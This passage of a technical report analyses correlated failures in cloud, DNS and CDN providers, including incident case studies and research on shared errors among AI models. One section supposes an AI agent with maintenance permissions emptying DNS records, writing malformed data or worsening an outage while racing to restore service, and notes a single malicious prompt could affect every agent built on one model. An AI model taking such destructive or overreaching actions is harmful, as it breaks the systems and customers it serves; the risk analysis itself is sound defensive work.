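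Adding a third provider with the same shared causes reduces the figure only from 0.108 to 0.100 percent. Keeping two providers and cutting β from 10 to 1 percent reduces it to 0.02 percent. Customers who already have two providers should therefore usually look for what those two have in common before they pay for another.

The 10 percent is more a convention than a measurement. The IAEA guide suggests it as a "presumably conservative" value for a first pass, to find which components need closer study. The guide was written with pumps and valves in mind, and data for software are scarce. Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2022) try to work around that scarcity in *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* by examining which features the copies of a piece of software share. Several values are therefore worth trying. At a β of 50 percent, both providers are down at the same time 0.5 percent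 of the time, which is only half as often as a single provider is.

The model also assumes that a shared cause always disables every provider in the group. The IAEA guide therefore recommends the more detailed alpha-factor model instead, which gives separate probabilities to failures of two, three or more components. It also recommends modelling known connections directly and using the general factor for the rest.

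Shared suppliers that the customer doesn't know about are part of β. *Icebergs in the Clouds* (2012) gives the example of two cloud storage companies whose private business arrangements hide that both rely on the same third company.

### Whether one AI model could be a common cause

If two providers use agents built on the same AI model to run their systems, the model is a coupling factor, like shared software or staff. The evidence on how much this matters comes from programming and forecasting tasks, not network operations.

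The most detailed experiment, in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026), repeated a 1986 study in which 27 people independently wrote the same missile-defence program. The 1986 programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would explain. The new experiment replaced the people with five coding agents, which used 23 AI models and wrote in three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed an initial test. On a million random inputs, two or more of those 48 programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 if their failures had been independent.

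Many of the programs contained the same geometrical mistake. They calculated the circle that passes through three points when the task required the smallest circle that contains them. Using different agents made identical failures only a little less common. When both programs in a pair had failures, they failed on exactly the same inputs in 34 of 52 pairs (65%) from the same agent and 87 of 158 pairs (55%) from different agents.

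Taking the majority answer of three programs still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Much of that improvement came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times. Without it, single programs would have averaged about 173 failures.

Forecasting studies also find that AI models share errors. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports an error correlation of 0.68 between two copies of the same model and 0.40 between different models, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical ones. By the paper's calculation, ten copies of one model are equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, and ten different models to about 2.2. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports higher correlations, from 0.74 to 0.82, between older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions, though some of the answers may have been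 in the models' training data.

Better models may not solve the problem. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites research showing that errors become more correlated as models become more capable, and that a model acting as a judge favours models similar to itself. A provider that has one AI model review another's changes may therefore get less protection than it expects.

Two agents with the same weakness might, however, run into it months apart, in which case a customer who uses both providers stays online. To fail together, the agents also need a common trigger, such as a new version of the model that both adopt on the same day, or an urgent fix to software that both use. An attacker can also supply the trigger. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that a single malicious prompt could affect every agent built on the same model.

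Until somebody measures this in real operations, the best approach is probably to increase β and see whether the decision changes. If identical agent mistakes account for another 10 percent of each provider's failures in the example above, β rises to 20 percent and both providers are down at the same time about 0.21 percent of the time, nearly twice as often as before. Using different AI models at the two providers should reduce the extra risk, but the experiments give little reason to think it would eliminate that risk.

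### How insurers model cloud failure

Insurers have a financial interest in these estimates. They can normally pay claims because only a few customers have losses at once, but the failure of a large cloud provider could bring thousands of claims together. EIOPA, the European Union's insurance authority, lists a cloud outage among the key scenarios for testing whether cyber insurers could survive a crisis.

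Lopez and Nkameni propose a way to run such tests that treats ordinary conditions separately from an extreme stress scenario. In ordinary conditions, only some of a provider's customers have an interruption. In the stress scenario, every customer of one provider loses service for the same length of time. They do not estimate how likely the stress scenario is, because there is too little historical data.

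Their formula for one customer's loss is more detailed than the service-hours formula. It multiplies the customer's revenue by the share of its cloud-based work that relies on the failed provider and by a loss that changes over time. The customer loses the full daily amount until a backup plan starts, then a reduced amount until the provider recovers. After that, the loss shrinks steadily to zero while the customer restores data and restarts its own systems.

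Suppose an outage lasts three days, a backup cuts the daily loss to 40 percent after the first day, and the customer needs two more days to recover, during which losses average half their level at the end of the outage. The loss is 1 + 2 × 0.4 = 1.8 days' worth during the outage and 0.4 during recovery, or 2.2 in all. Without a backup, the loss is 3 + 1 = 4 days' worth, and counting only the provider's downtime would miss a quarter of it.

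Lopez and Nkameni tested the method on 5,000 invented small and medium-sized companies and five invented providers. An insurer aiming for a set level of profit usually did best with the most exposure to the provider most likely to fail, because premiums rise with expected claims. They point out that a provider can be attractive to an insurer in ordinary years and still create a dangerous concentration. The assumed chances of failure, from 22 to 81 percent a year, are partly based on a 2018 report from the insurance market Lloyd's and do not describe any real company.

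Even the cost of one day's outage is uncertain. The Lloyd's report uses an assumed loss of 1/365 of a company's annual revenue, or 0.27 percent. Cybersecurity professionals surveyed by the analytics firm CyberCube and the reinsurer Munich Re estimated that a day without the most critical cloud provider would cost about 1 percent of annual revenue, according to Insurance Business' *Ransomware still dominates, but systemic events are harder to model*. Their estimate is almost four times as high, but it is based on opinion rather than recorded losses.

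Estimates for real events also vary widely. Insurance Journal's *CyberCube* (2025) reported that, days after the AWS outage of October 2025, CyberCube estimated insurers would lose between $38 million and $581 million. The headline suggested a figure near the bottom of that range. The Casualty Actuarial Society notes that policies covering a supplier's failure often pay nothing for the first eight hours or more. Insured losses can therefore be small even when the total damage is large, which makes them a poor substitute for total damage in a regulator's estimate.

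Insurers' exposure to such events is growing. S&P Global's *Soft Market, Hard Reality* reports that competition is leading some insurers to extend their cover for failures at customers' suppliers, so one event is more likely to hit many policies. In 2026, CyberCube urged catastrophe modelers to start including AI. If AI becomes part of companies' core operations, AI suppliers could become shared points of failure, as cloud providers are.

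### Where the formula fails

Service-hours measure only lost service. If an intruder copies the records of all 160 dependent services in ten minutes without interrupting any of them, the formula gives zero. A better estimate for stolen data would use the number of people whose records the intruder could read and how sensitive those records are. If the intruder takes a key for signing tokens, the estimate also has to include every service that would accept a token forged with that key.

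The formula can also give zero for corrupted data. Suppose an agent begins writing wrong balances to a bank's database. The bank keeps nightly backups for 14 days and discovers the error on day 20, so every backup it still has contains wrong balances. Staff would have to rebuild the accounts from transaction records or other banks' data, and the bank may already have refused payments or approved loans based on false figures. The relevant time runs from the first wrong entry until the bank has corrected the last one, even if its website never went down.

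A customer's recovery can also take much longer than the provider's outage, or never finish. When a data centre belonging to the French cloud company OVHcloud burned down in 2021, some customers lost their backups too because the backups were in the same building. For those customers, the length of the provider's outage was a poor measure of the damage. A defender should therefore record both how long the provider takes to return and how long the customer takes to recover fully, and count permanently lost data separately.

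## What cloud and DNS outages show

Real failures are the best check on estimates like these. Five are especially useful: the outages at AWS in October 2025, Microsoft 365 in November 2026, Google Cloud in June 2025 and Facebook in October 2021, and the attack on the DNS company Dyn in October 2016. We start with AWS because Amazon published an almost minute-by-minute account of its outage.

### How AWS emptied its own DNS record

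At 11:48 pm Pacific time on 19 October 2025, programs in AWS's Northern Virginia region could no longer find DynamoDB, a database service. Many other AWS services store operating data in DynamoDB, so they began to fail too, and so did customers' apps such as Slack and Snapchat. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the failure to the software that keeps DynamoDB's DNS records up to date.

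AWS maintains hundreds of thousands of these records and has to change them whenever it adds capacity or a machine breaks. It divides the work between two programs. The DNS Planner monitors the load balancers, which distribute requests among servers, and regularly writes a new plan for which load balancers should receive traffic. The DNS Enactor carries out the plan by changing the records in Route 53, Amazon's DNS service. AWS runs three independent copies of the Enactor, each in a different zone, so that updates continue if one zone fails.

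Before an Enactor applies a plan, it checks that the plan is newer than the last one applied. It makes this check only once, then updates DynamoDB's endpoints, the names at which programs reach the service, one after another. This usually takes very little time, but that night one Enactor ran into unusually long delays. With invented plan numbers, the sequence was as follows:

1. The slow Enactor picked up plan 100, confirmed that it was newer than plan 99, and started applying it.
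2. While it was stuck, the Planner kept writing new plans and reached plan 140.
3. A faster Enactor applied plan 140 to every endpoint, then started a clean-up that deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied.
4. The slow Enactor reached the main regional endpoint and replaced plan 140 with plan 100. Its check was out of date by then, so nothing stopped it.
5. The clean-up deleted plan 100, which removed every address from the record that programs were using.

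A lookup for DynamoDB now returned nothing. The automation couldn't repair the record, because deleting the active plan had left every Enactor unable to apply another one. Engineers had to correct it by hand.

Each part of this design has a sensible purpose. Three Enactors protect against the loss of a zone, the check is meant to keep old plans out, and the clean-up removes plans that nobody should need. The failure came from how the parts interacted, so testing any one part alone would probably have missed it. Repeating the check immediately before each change would probably have kept the old plan out.

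Engineers identified the DNS problem after 50 minutes. By 1:15 am, they had used temporary workarounds to restore some internal tools they needed for the rest of the repair. They restored all the DNS records by 2:25 am, and customers could reconnect over the next 15 minutes as their stored copies of the empty record expired.

### Why AWS needed another twelve hours

DNS was working again in under three hours, but the event lasted about fourteen and a half hours, until 2:20 pm. Most of the delay came from systems that had fallen behind while DynamoDB was unreachable.

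The largest problem was in EC2, the service that rents out virtual servers. EC2's management software holds a lease on each physical machine, a time-limited record that lets it track and change what runs there. To keep a lease, the software must complete a check of the machine every few minutes, and those checks depend on DynamoDB. During the outage, the leases gradually expired. Virtual servers already running stayed up, as static stability is meant to ensure, but AWS could not start new ones on a machine without a lease.

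When DynamoDB returned, the software tried to renew the leases across the whole region. There were so many leases that attempts timed out before they finished, and the software queued more work to retry them. AWS calls this congestive collapse.

A simplified example shows why waiting doesn't help. Suppose the software can renew 1,000 leases a minute and each request expires after ten minutes. If 100,000 machines need a lease at once, it renews 10,000 in the first ten minutes and the other 90,000 requests expire. If it still has to work through the expired requests while new ones join the back of the queue, every request expires before the software reaches it, so the software is fully busy but renews no leases.

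AWS had no established procedure for this situation. After trying several other measures, engineers limited the incoming work at 4:14 am and began restarting selected management machines, which emptied their queues. All the leases were back by 5:28 am.

That exposed another backlog, in the system that distributes the network settings new virtual servers need to communicate. It had hours of changes to catch up on, so servers started but had no working connection. Distribution times returned to normal at 10:36 am.

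The missing network settings then caused errors in the health checks for AWS's load balancers. The checking system put new servers into use before their settings had arrived, so it sometimes marked working equipment as broken. Load balancers dropped out of DNS when a check failed and returned when the next one succeeded. The constant switching overloaded the checking system, causing it to take more healthy capacity out of service. At 9:36 am engineers turned off the automatic removal, and the connection errors stopped.

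Some of the damage also spread outside Northern Virginia, so a company with all its servers in Europe could still have had trouble. For about an hour and a half, customers who signed in to AWS's management website with certain kinds of account got errors, even when they wanted to manage servers in other regions. Customers of Redshift, a data-analysis service, could not run queries with one common type of credential in any region, because a defect made Redshift look up user groups in Northern Virginia.

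The website for contacting AWS support also stopped working for nearly three hours, even though it had switched to another region as planned. AWS had designed the website to ignore a system that supplies account details if that system failed to respond. Instead, the system returned invalid data, and the website locked out legitimate customers.

The outage duration to use in a damage estimate depends on what the customer needed. Customers that had enough servers already running and didn't need DynamoDB may have noticed nothing. Those that relied only on DynamoDB lost it for just under three hours. Those that had to start new servers faced failures or errors for up to 14 hours, and some Redshift customers waited more than 28 hours. An estimate based only on the DNS repair time would have been about right for the customers that relied only on DynamoDB, but far too low for those that needed new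 servers and for those Redshift customers.

### Microsoft 365, November 2026

Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service, failed because of a bad change that was already four months old. Users reach the service through a group of gateway servers, and in July 2026 Microsoft began installing a fix for the Windows software on them. According to Microsoft's preliminary report, quoted in Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* (2026), the update spread over several weeks and "no issues were observed".

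The fix contained a latent defect. Under heavy load, processes on a gateway server competed for the same locked resource until the server ran out of computing power and memory and stopped responding. *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) also reports that the problem was worse on newer machines with more processor cores, and that Microsoft had tested the fix under load only on older machines with fewer cores.

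Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), published on 20 November, lists three conditions that set off the defect on 12 November. Planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from the chat and meeting service Teams had moved onto the Exchange gateways, and North American use was at its daily peak. Microsoft says that even together these conditions are normal and would have caused no disruption without the defect.

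Simple arithmetic suggests how ordinary conditions could stop so many servers. EconoTimes' *Microsoft Says More Than 80% of Gateway Servers Went Unresponsive* (2026) reports that nearly 14 percent of the gateway's capacity was out of service. If traffic spreads evenly, each remaining server has about 16 percent more work (1 ÷ 0.86). If servers normally run at 60 percent of their planned maximum load, the lost capacity raises this to about 70 percent, and a further 10 percent of traffic from Teams raises it to 77 percent. Servers that can carry their full planned load would still cope, but not if the defect makes them stop responding at 75 percent.

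When a server stopped responding, Microsoft's traffic management automatically sent its users to healthy servers. This is usually the right response, but here it pushed those servers past the same limit. In under two hours, more than 80 percent of the servers were unresponsive. If all the original traffic had gone to the remaining fifth, each would have received about five times its normal load. Nobody knew that the servers' real capacity was lower than planned, so entering the planned capacity into the overload model described earlier would not have revealed this danger.

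Microsoft had two further protections against such a failure. It divides the gateway into regional units that are supposed to fail separately, but they did not stop the spread, which the preliminary report attributed to "a separate issue" without explaining it. Microsoft also runs a second, differently built gateway system. Teams, the file service OneDrive and the document service SharePoint could move to it, but Exchange was too large. The backup that made Teams more reliable also made the problem worse for Exchange, because an automatic Teams failover about 15 hours before the outage had added load to the Exchange gateways.

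Engineers received an alert at 16:20 UTC. It took them about three hours to work out that traffic had not grown and that the remaining servers were handling the load of missing ones. They restarted servers, tried to bypass faulty components and changed some machines' settings, but none of this had worked by 22:00 UTC. Servers that came back stopped again as soon as they received traffic.

The usual tools for reversing a change didn't help either, because they work best on recent changes and this one was months old. Engineers had to write an update that restored the earlier behaviour of the Windows code. They began installing it at 07:20 UTC on 13 November, 15 hours after the alert, and brought servers back in batches, starting with Asia Pacific and then Europe (Office Watch, *Microsoft 365 outage*, 2026). The outage officially ended at 16:10 UTC, after 23 hours and 50 minutes. Giret (2026)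 reports in *Microsoft Declared "Code Red" Alert After Historic Service Outage* that Microsoft is planning changes so that it can address major outages within an hour.

Microsoft had released the fix in stages over a period of weeks while watching for problems, but this did not catch the defect. A staged rollout tests a change only under the conditions that occur during the rollout, so it can't reveal a fault that needs a heavier load than any server receives in that time.

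### Google Cloud, June 2025

A Google Cloud outage on 12 June 2025 also started with code that had seemed harmless, but the failure spread much faster. According to Google's incident report, on 29 May the company added code to Service Control, the system that checks whether requests to its cloud are authorised and within the customer's limits. Google released the code region by region, but the faulty part never ran during the release because it needed a type of policy record that did not yet exist.

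On 12 June a new policy record with blank fields entered the database. Google's systems copied it around the world within seconds, and Service Control crashed wherever it tried to read the record. Google had released the code in stages, but not the data that triggered it. Requests failed across many Google products and at companies that relied on them, including Cloudflare.

Google's engineers began working on the problem within two minutes and found the cause within ten. The code had an emergency off switch, and within about 40 minutes they had used it everywhere. Smaller regions recovered first. In the large Iowa region, so many copies of Service Control restarted together that they overloaded the database they read from, and recovery took up to two hours and 40 minutes. Some products had lingering problems, and the incident lasted more than seven hours. Customers waited nearly an hour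 for the first official notice because the outage had taken down Google's status page.

### Facebook, October 2021

On 4 October 2021, Facebook engineers were doing routine maintenance on the private network that connects the company's data centres. A command meant to assess available capacity disconnected all the data centres. A tool was supposed to block such commands, but a bug stopped it from working. Santosh Janardhan, the company's head of infrastructure, published this account the next day.

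Facebook's DNS servers were in smaller sites outside the data centres and were still running. The company had programmed them to withdraw from the internet if they could not reach a data centre, assuming that the fault would then be in the local connection. When the whole private network failed, every DNS server withdrew. Browsers could no longer find Facebook, Instagram or WhatsApp, and many other DNS services received a flood of repeated lookups.

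The loss of DNS also broke many of the internal tools that staff would have used to investigate. They couldn't reach the data centres remotely, and Facebook's separate emergency network was down too. The company sent engineers to the buildings, where strict security slowed their entry and made the equipment hard to change. The outage lasted about six hours. Facebook did not publish how long it took to identify the cause, but access was clearly a large part of the delay. An emergency route is of little use if it fails along with the normal one, or if nobody has tested whether it would.

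### Dyn, October 2016

A deliberate attack caused the Dyn outage. The attackers had taken control of many poorly secured devices, such as cameras and home routers, and used them to flood Dyn's name servers with traffic. Dyn estimated that the attack used up to 100,000 devices. Many users couldn't reach sites such as Twitter, Reddit and GitHub. The outage affected every service that relied on Dyn alone for DNS, including indirect customers such as Pinterest.

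Dyn recognised the attack quickly and was telling customers about it within roughly half an hour. It restored service after about two hours, but another wave began two and a half hours later, and some effects continued until 20:30 UTC, more than nine hours after the start. Ordinary DNS systems made the flood worse by retrying unanswered queries, which by Dyn's account raised traffic to between ten and twenty times normal across many addresses. Dyn could not simply block these retries because they were legitimate, and they were hard to tell apart from the attack traffic.

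### Overload during recovery

Finding the cause took only a small part of each outage for which the times are known, except at Microsoft.

| Outage | Trigger | How it spread | Cause found after | Recovered after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS, 2025 | A clean-up deleted the DNS plan in use | Other services relied on DynamoDB | 50 minutes | 14.5 hours |
| Microsoft 365, 2026 | High load set off a defect from July | Users moved to healthy servers, which then failed | More than 3 hours | Almost 24 hours |
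| Google Cloud, 2025 | A policy record had blank fields | Google's database copied it worldwide | 10 minutes | More than 7 hours |
| Facebook, 2021 | A maintenance command cut the private network | DNS servers withdrew from the internet | Not published | About 6 hours |
| Dyn, 2016 | Attackers flooded the name servers | Sites had no other DNS provider | About half an hour | More than 9 hours, in two waves |

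The delays had different technical causes, but overload was a problem at AWS, Microsoft, Google and Dyn. When a service comes back, it often has to handle a backlog of blocked work and repeated requests, as in the Azure failure of February 2026.

Facebook was an exception because its engineers increased the load gradually without a second collapse. They knew that turning everything on at once could cause new crashes. A sudden return could also have damaged electrical systems, because the power use of individual data centres had dropped by tens of megawatts. The engineers had practised restarting large parts of the company's systems in regular drills, but they had never simulated the loss of its entire private network.

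Because of overload, doubling the length of a fault more than doubles the harm. AWS's leases expired gradually over more than two and a half hours. If engineers had restored DNS in ten minutes, many leases would probably have survived, and the software might have renewed the rest. Defenders estimating the benefit of a faster undo should count the backlog it prevents as well as the minutes it saves. Anyone who assumes that service returns as soon as the bad setting is gone will often underestimate the length of a large outage by several hours.

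ThousandEyes' *AWS Outage Analysis* (2025), based on the network-monitoring company's own measurements, similarly shows that packet loss at the edge of AWS's network cleared early but connections to services kept timing out. Even after AWS declared the event over, recovery varied between the services ThousandEyes monitored. Customers then had to clear their own queues and reconnect their own programs. ThousandEyes warns that a two-hour repair can require eight more hours of gradual recovery.

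### What an agent's mistake could reproduce

An AI agent could repeat the Facebook failure without any unusual coincidence. This could happen if the agent had permission to run maintenance commands, issued a plausible but wrong one, and the safety check was faulty. The check matters most because a working one would stop the command whether a person or an agent issued it.

The Google failure would be almost as easy to reproduce. An agent that manages customers' limits might write one malformed record to a database, and the system would copy it everywhere within seconds. Reviewing the agent's code would not prevent this if nobody reviewed the data it writes.

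The race between the two Enactors that emptied the DNS record at AWS in 2025 required rare timing. An agent that could edit the record directly could empty it with a single wrong instruction, without that timing. Defenders should therefore consider that an agent could empty the record by mistake.

Agents may make many more changes than people do, so their changes could also overlap more often. Suppose a company makes 100 changes a day at random times and each takes one minute. There are 4,950 pairs of changes, and each pair has about a 0.14 percent chance of overlapping, so about seven pairs overlap each day. With 1,000 changes a day, there are 499,500 pairs and about 694 overlaps, roughly a hundred times as many. Most overlaps are harmless, but a defect that appears only when two changes overlap would have far more chances to occur.

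The Microsoft failure falls somewhere in between. An agent that writes software could introduce the same kind of defect as a human programmer, and the same inadequate tests would miss it. The defect caused a failure only when three conditions coincided, but all three were routine, so they were likely to coincide eventually. The delay of more than three months is especially awkward for anyone supervising an agent, because watching the system closely for a few hours after each change would have shown nothing wrong.

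An agent might do the most harm while engineers are repairing an outage. Restarting failed servers, moving users to healthy ones and replacing machines that fail a health check are all reasonable responses to a small fault. At AWS and Microsoft, automated versions of these responses spread or prolonged the failure, and AWS's engineers made progress partly by slowing or switching off automation. An agent told to restore service as fast as possible could easily make the outage worse. It could also be unavailable when engineers need it, if it or its tools run on the provider that has failed.

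Of these outages, only the Dyn attack does not closely resemble a mistake an authorised agent could make, because it required deliberate control of many outside devices. It is more relevant to an agent directed by an attacker, and such an attack does not require access to the provider's own systems.

### How far to trust these accounts

Most of what outsiders know about these failures comes from the companies that caused them, because only their engineers have the internal records. A detailed report can be credible when it admits something embarrassing, as AWS did when it said it had no procedure for recovering the leases. But companies choose which details to publish, and they have customers to reassure and legal claims to consider.

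Microsoft's account changed within a week. The preliminary report of 15 November attributed the missing 14 percent of capacity to an unrelated issue the day before, but the final report attributed the reduced capacity to planned maintenance. Both may describe the same event, but the difference matters to defenders because a company can postpone maintenance but not a breakdown. Office Watch, explaining the preliminary report, said that no email had been lost. The final report acknowledged that some messages never reached their recipients and described previously undisclosed failures, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft Admits Some Emails Bounced During Global Outlook Outage, Reveals New Failures* (2026).

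The reported length of an outage depends on who measures it. Redmond (2026), in *The Great Exchange Online Outage of November 2026*, found that his organisation's email was down for nearly 18 hours, about six hours less than the official figure. He also noticed that Microsoft's incident page showed a start time more than six hours too early, apparently by mistake. 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* notes that Microsoft did not declare the incident resolved until 04:15 UTC on 14 November, twelve hours after the official end of the impact, because it was still monitoring the service and clearing delayed email. Anyone comparing outages should use the same start and end points for each.

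Independent measurements can check some of this. ThousandEyes recorded packet loss near AWS's Virginia data centres within about a minute of the start time that Amazon later gave. However, ThousandEyes' first update had put the start about an hour later and reported no related network events, so outside observers revise their accounts too. Their measurements also can't confirm the cause. ThousandEyes took its explanation of the two Enactors from Amazon's report, so that explanation isn't independent evidence.

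Famous outages are also an unrepresentative sample, because companies rarely publish a full report on a bad change that a safety check stopped or a defect that was never triggered. These five cases can show that a kind of failure is possible, but not how often it happens or what fraction of such mistakes existing defences catch.

The four accidents are also an incomplete guide to attacks. Engineers at AWS or Facebook could generally trust their records, and their repairs stayed in place. An intruder with access to the same systems could alter the records, disable the recovery tools beforehand or undo each repair, so recovery would probably take longer. An outside attack may be easier to recover from, since Dyn had no corrupted systems to rebuild once the flood of traffic stopped.

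Attackers can also misjudge how far the damage will spread. According to the US Department of Justice, the group that attacked the DNS company Dyn wanted to take Sony's PlayStation gaming network offline. The attack also disrupted Twitter, PayPal, Netflix and a university in New Hampshire, because they used Dyn too.

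## What outages at content delivery networks show

Outages at CDNs can spread even faster than those at cloud and DNS companies, because a CDN sends new settings to its whole network almost at once. CDNs do this partly for security. If attackers find a new way to make automated traffic look human, they can get through to every site the CDN protects until it updates its filter. Cloudflare therefore rebuilds the data for its bot filter every few minutes and sends it to data centres in hundreds of cities.

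Customers' own settings travel the same way. A new DNS record or security rule reaches 90 percent of Cloudflare's servers within seconds, according to Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), a plan the company published after two large outages. Until then, Cloudflare had released software much more carefully than settings. A new software version first handled employees' traffic, then a growing share of customers' traffic, starting with customers on the free plan. If errors rose, the release system could undo the change automatically. Settings skipped all these steps, even though a bad setting can stop a server as completely as bad software.

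Security doesn't always require such speed. Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla (2025) write in *Azure Front Door* that Microsoft's CDN of that name releases new attack signatures daily, in stages, with more than 12 hours of waiting time. But it sent customers' own settings worldwide in five to ten minutes, which they call normal for the industry. Much of the pressure for speed therefore comes from customers who expect their changes to take effect right away.

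### Cloudflare, 18 November 2025

Cloudflare's worst outage since 2019 began with a change to database permissions. At 11:05 UTC, engineers started running each query under its user's account instead of a shared system account, to limit the harm one user's bad query could do to others. The change also let users see the underlying tables, which were in a database called "r0". A program that asked for a list of columns had previously received only those in the main database, "default", but now it received the columns in "r0" too.

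One of the programs that queried for such a list builds the bot filter's feature file. A feature is a trait of a request that a machine-learning model uses to predict whether the request came from a bot. The program's query did not specify a database, so the program received duplicate rows and wrote them into the file as extra features.

The software that handles traffic on Cloudflare's servers had reserved memory for at most 200 features. Only about 60 were in use, but the new file had more than 200. The software checked the number, but its programmers had not written code to handle a failed check, so it crashed and visitors got an error page. Cloudflare says the file doubled in size, which would mean only about 120 features, and does not explain how the number passed 200.

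The program rebuilt the file every five minutes, while engineers were still updating the database machines one group at a time. The file was bad only if the query ran on an updated machine. With a third of the machines updated, for example, each new file would have had a one-in-three chance of breaking the network, and the next good file would have repaired it. Although the database update was gradual, even one updated machine could send a bad file to Cloudflare's network worldwide.

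As a result, the network failed, recovered and failed again until every machine was producing bad files. Engineers suspected an attack because internal errors rarely come and go, and there had recently been a series of very large floods of junk traffic. Then Cloudflare's status page went down too, although it runs entirely on other companies' equipment. That turned out to be a coincidence, but it convinced some of the team that an attacker was targeting both the network and the status page.

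| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11:05 | Engineers deployed the database change |
| 11:20 to 11:28 | Websites began to return errors |
| 11:31 | An automated test detected the problem |
| 13:05 | Engineers routed two internal services around the failing software, which reduced the damage |
| 13:37 | They were confident that the feature file was the trigger |
| 14:24 | They stopped the production of new files |
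| 14:30 | They sent out an earlier, good file, and most traffic flowed again |
| 17:06 | The last services recovered |

Cloudflare's account gives both 11:20 and 11:28 as the start of the outage, and ThousandEyes (2025) observed the first failures from outside at about 11:30. The later *Code Orange* plan lists its length as about two hours and ten minutes, which doesn't match the timeline. Three hours is a better figure for a damage estimate.

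Finding the cause took more than two thirds of those three hours, unlike at AWS, where recovery took most of the time. The first visible symptom was in Workers KV, a storage service that many other Cloudflare products use, so engineers spent much of the time restricting traffic and accounts there. Once they knew which file was causing the outage, they replaced it in less than an hour.

Cloudflare was moving customers to a new version of its traffic software, and those still on the old version had a different problem. The old version kept running but gave every visitor a bot score of zero, so sites that blocked bots also turned away large numbers of real people. A monitor that counted only server errors would have missed the incorrect scores.

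### Why customers could not log in to switch away

Customers normally move traffic off Cloudflare by logging in to its dashboard and changing the settings. But the login page used Turnstile, Cloudflare's test for telling people from bots, which ran on the failing network. Customers could still make changes if they were already logged in or had an API token, a credential that lets a program change settings without a login page, but most others could not log in.

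Logins to Cloudflare's dashboard failed from 11:30 to 13:10. They failed again from 14:40 to 15:30, after most websites had recovered, because a backlog of login attempts overloaded the dashboard. A customer whose emergency plan began with logging in to Cloudflare could not start it until 13:10.

Companies also use Cloudflare Access to check staff before letting them into internal systems. Most new sign-ins through Access failed until 13:05, even if the internal system was running normally elsewhere. Security systems also kept some of Cloudflare's engineers from the tools they needed for the repair, a problem similar to Facebook's in 2021.

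### Cloudflare, 5 December 2025

Less than three weeks later, Cloudflare caused another outage while protecting its customers from a flaw that researchers had found in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. The flaw let attackers run their own programs on a site's servers without signing in. React's developers gave it the highest possible severity score, 10.0 (TechInformed, 2025).

Cloudflare's filter inspected up to 128 kilobytes of each request, and engineers raised this limit to one megabyte to catch more attacks. They released the larger limit gradually, and during the release they noticed that an internal testing tool couldn't handle it. They didn't need the tool at the time and it had no effect on customers' traffic, so they turned it off through the global settings system, which reached every server within about a minute.

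The emergency switch had worked many times before, and the engineers followed the written procedure when they used it. But nobody had used it on a rule that runs another set of rules. The software correctly skipped the other set, but a bug that had been in the code for years made it try to read that set's results, which did not exist.

According to Cloudflare (2025), the failure began at 08:47 UTC and affected customers who accounted for 28 percent of its web traffic (28 percent of applications, according to the later plan). Automated alerts led engineers to declare an incident at 08:50, and they had reversed the change everywhere by 09:12, 25 minutes after the failure began. Diagnosis was much quicker than in November because the failure immediately followed a change by engineers and did not come and go.

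The change reached almost the entire network, but it cut off service only for customers who were on the old version of the traffic software and used a standard set of Cloudflare's rules. If traffic is spread evenly, about 280 of every 1,000 services behind Cloudflare were down for 25 minutes, a loss of roughly 117 service-hours. Assuming that every service failed would have given an estimate of 417. The new version, written in a different programming language, did not have the bug. In November, the new version had crashed while the old one kept running. Having two versions reduced the damage both times, although Cloudflare was running both only because it had not finished replacing the old one.

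In Cloudflare's December outage, an urgent security fix took down the sites it was supposed to protect. Senator Mark Warner blamed the failures of November 2026 on companies rushing to fix flaws that AI tools find faster than companies can repair them, Gioino reported, but that explanation remains unproven.

After its November outage, Cloudflare decided to release settings gradually, but it had not finished the work by 5 December. By spring 2026, it reported that most of its internal settings changes no longer reached the whole network at once.

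### Cloudflare, 20 February 2026

The clean-up job that withdrew customers' network addresses in February 2026 was part of this safety work. Some customers bring their own blocks of addresses to Cloudflare, which announces them to the rest of the internet so that traffic for those addresses reaches its network. If Cloudflare stops announcing a block, other networks have no route to it and connections time out. Cloudflare used to remove blocks manually when customers asked, but it considered this risky, so its engineers automated the task. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage* (2026) points out that a change meant to improve reliability contributed to the outage.

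According to *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026), a job queried Cloudflare's address system for the address blocks waiting for deletion but left the filter's value empty, so the system ignored the filter and returned every block.

The job worked through the list gradually, which limited the damage. Between 17:56 and 18:46 UTC, it withdrew about 1,100 of the 4,306 blocks. At that rate, withdrawing them all would have taken about three and a quarter hours. Engineers started investigating after 17 minutes, when a website for Cloudflare's own public DNS service stopped working, and took another 33 minutes to find and stop the job. If it had withdrawn the blocks as quickly as the November file spread, the engineers could not have stopped it before it withdrew the rest.

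Undoing the damage took much longer. About 800 blocks were back by around 20:20, and many customers could restore their own blocks through the dashboard. For the other 300, the job had also deleted the records that linked the blocks to Cloudflare's products, and engineers had to send those records to every server again, finishing at 23:03. Tuber and Trumic give the total as six hours and seven minutes, but their timeline adds up to an hour less.

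One affected customer was Laravel Cloud, a hosting service for web applications. It tried to restore its addresses at about 19:40 and found them locked in the dashboard. Laravel (2026) put its total downtime at about three hours and 15 minutes. Affected customers might not have suspected Cloudflare at first, because the missing addresses were their own. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026 (So Far)* (2026), a mid-year list by the trade magazine CRN, ranked this outage first.

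Cloudflare had tested what happens when a customer asks to remove a block, but not what happens when a program deletes customers' data without anyone requesting it. The sample data in its test system was also not realistic enough to expose the fault.

### Fastly, Azure Front Door and CrowdStrike

On 8 June 2021, a valid settings change by a single customer triggered a worldwide outage at Fastly, a CDN. The change happened to meet the conditions for a hidden bug in software that Fastly had begun releasing on 12 May, and 85 percent of Fastly's network returned errors. The sites that failed included Amazon, Reddit, the BBC and the *New York Times*, according to Fortune (2021).

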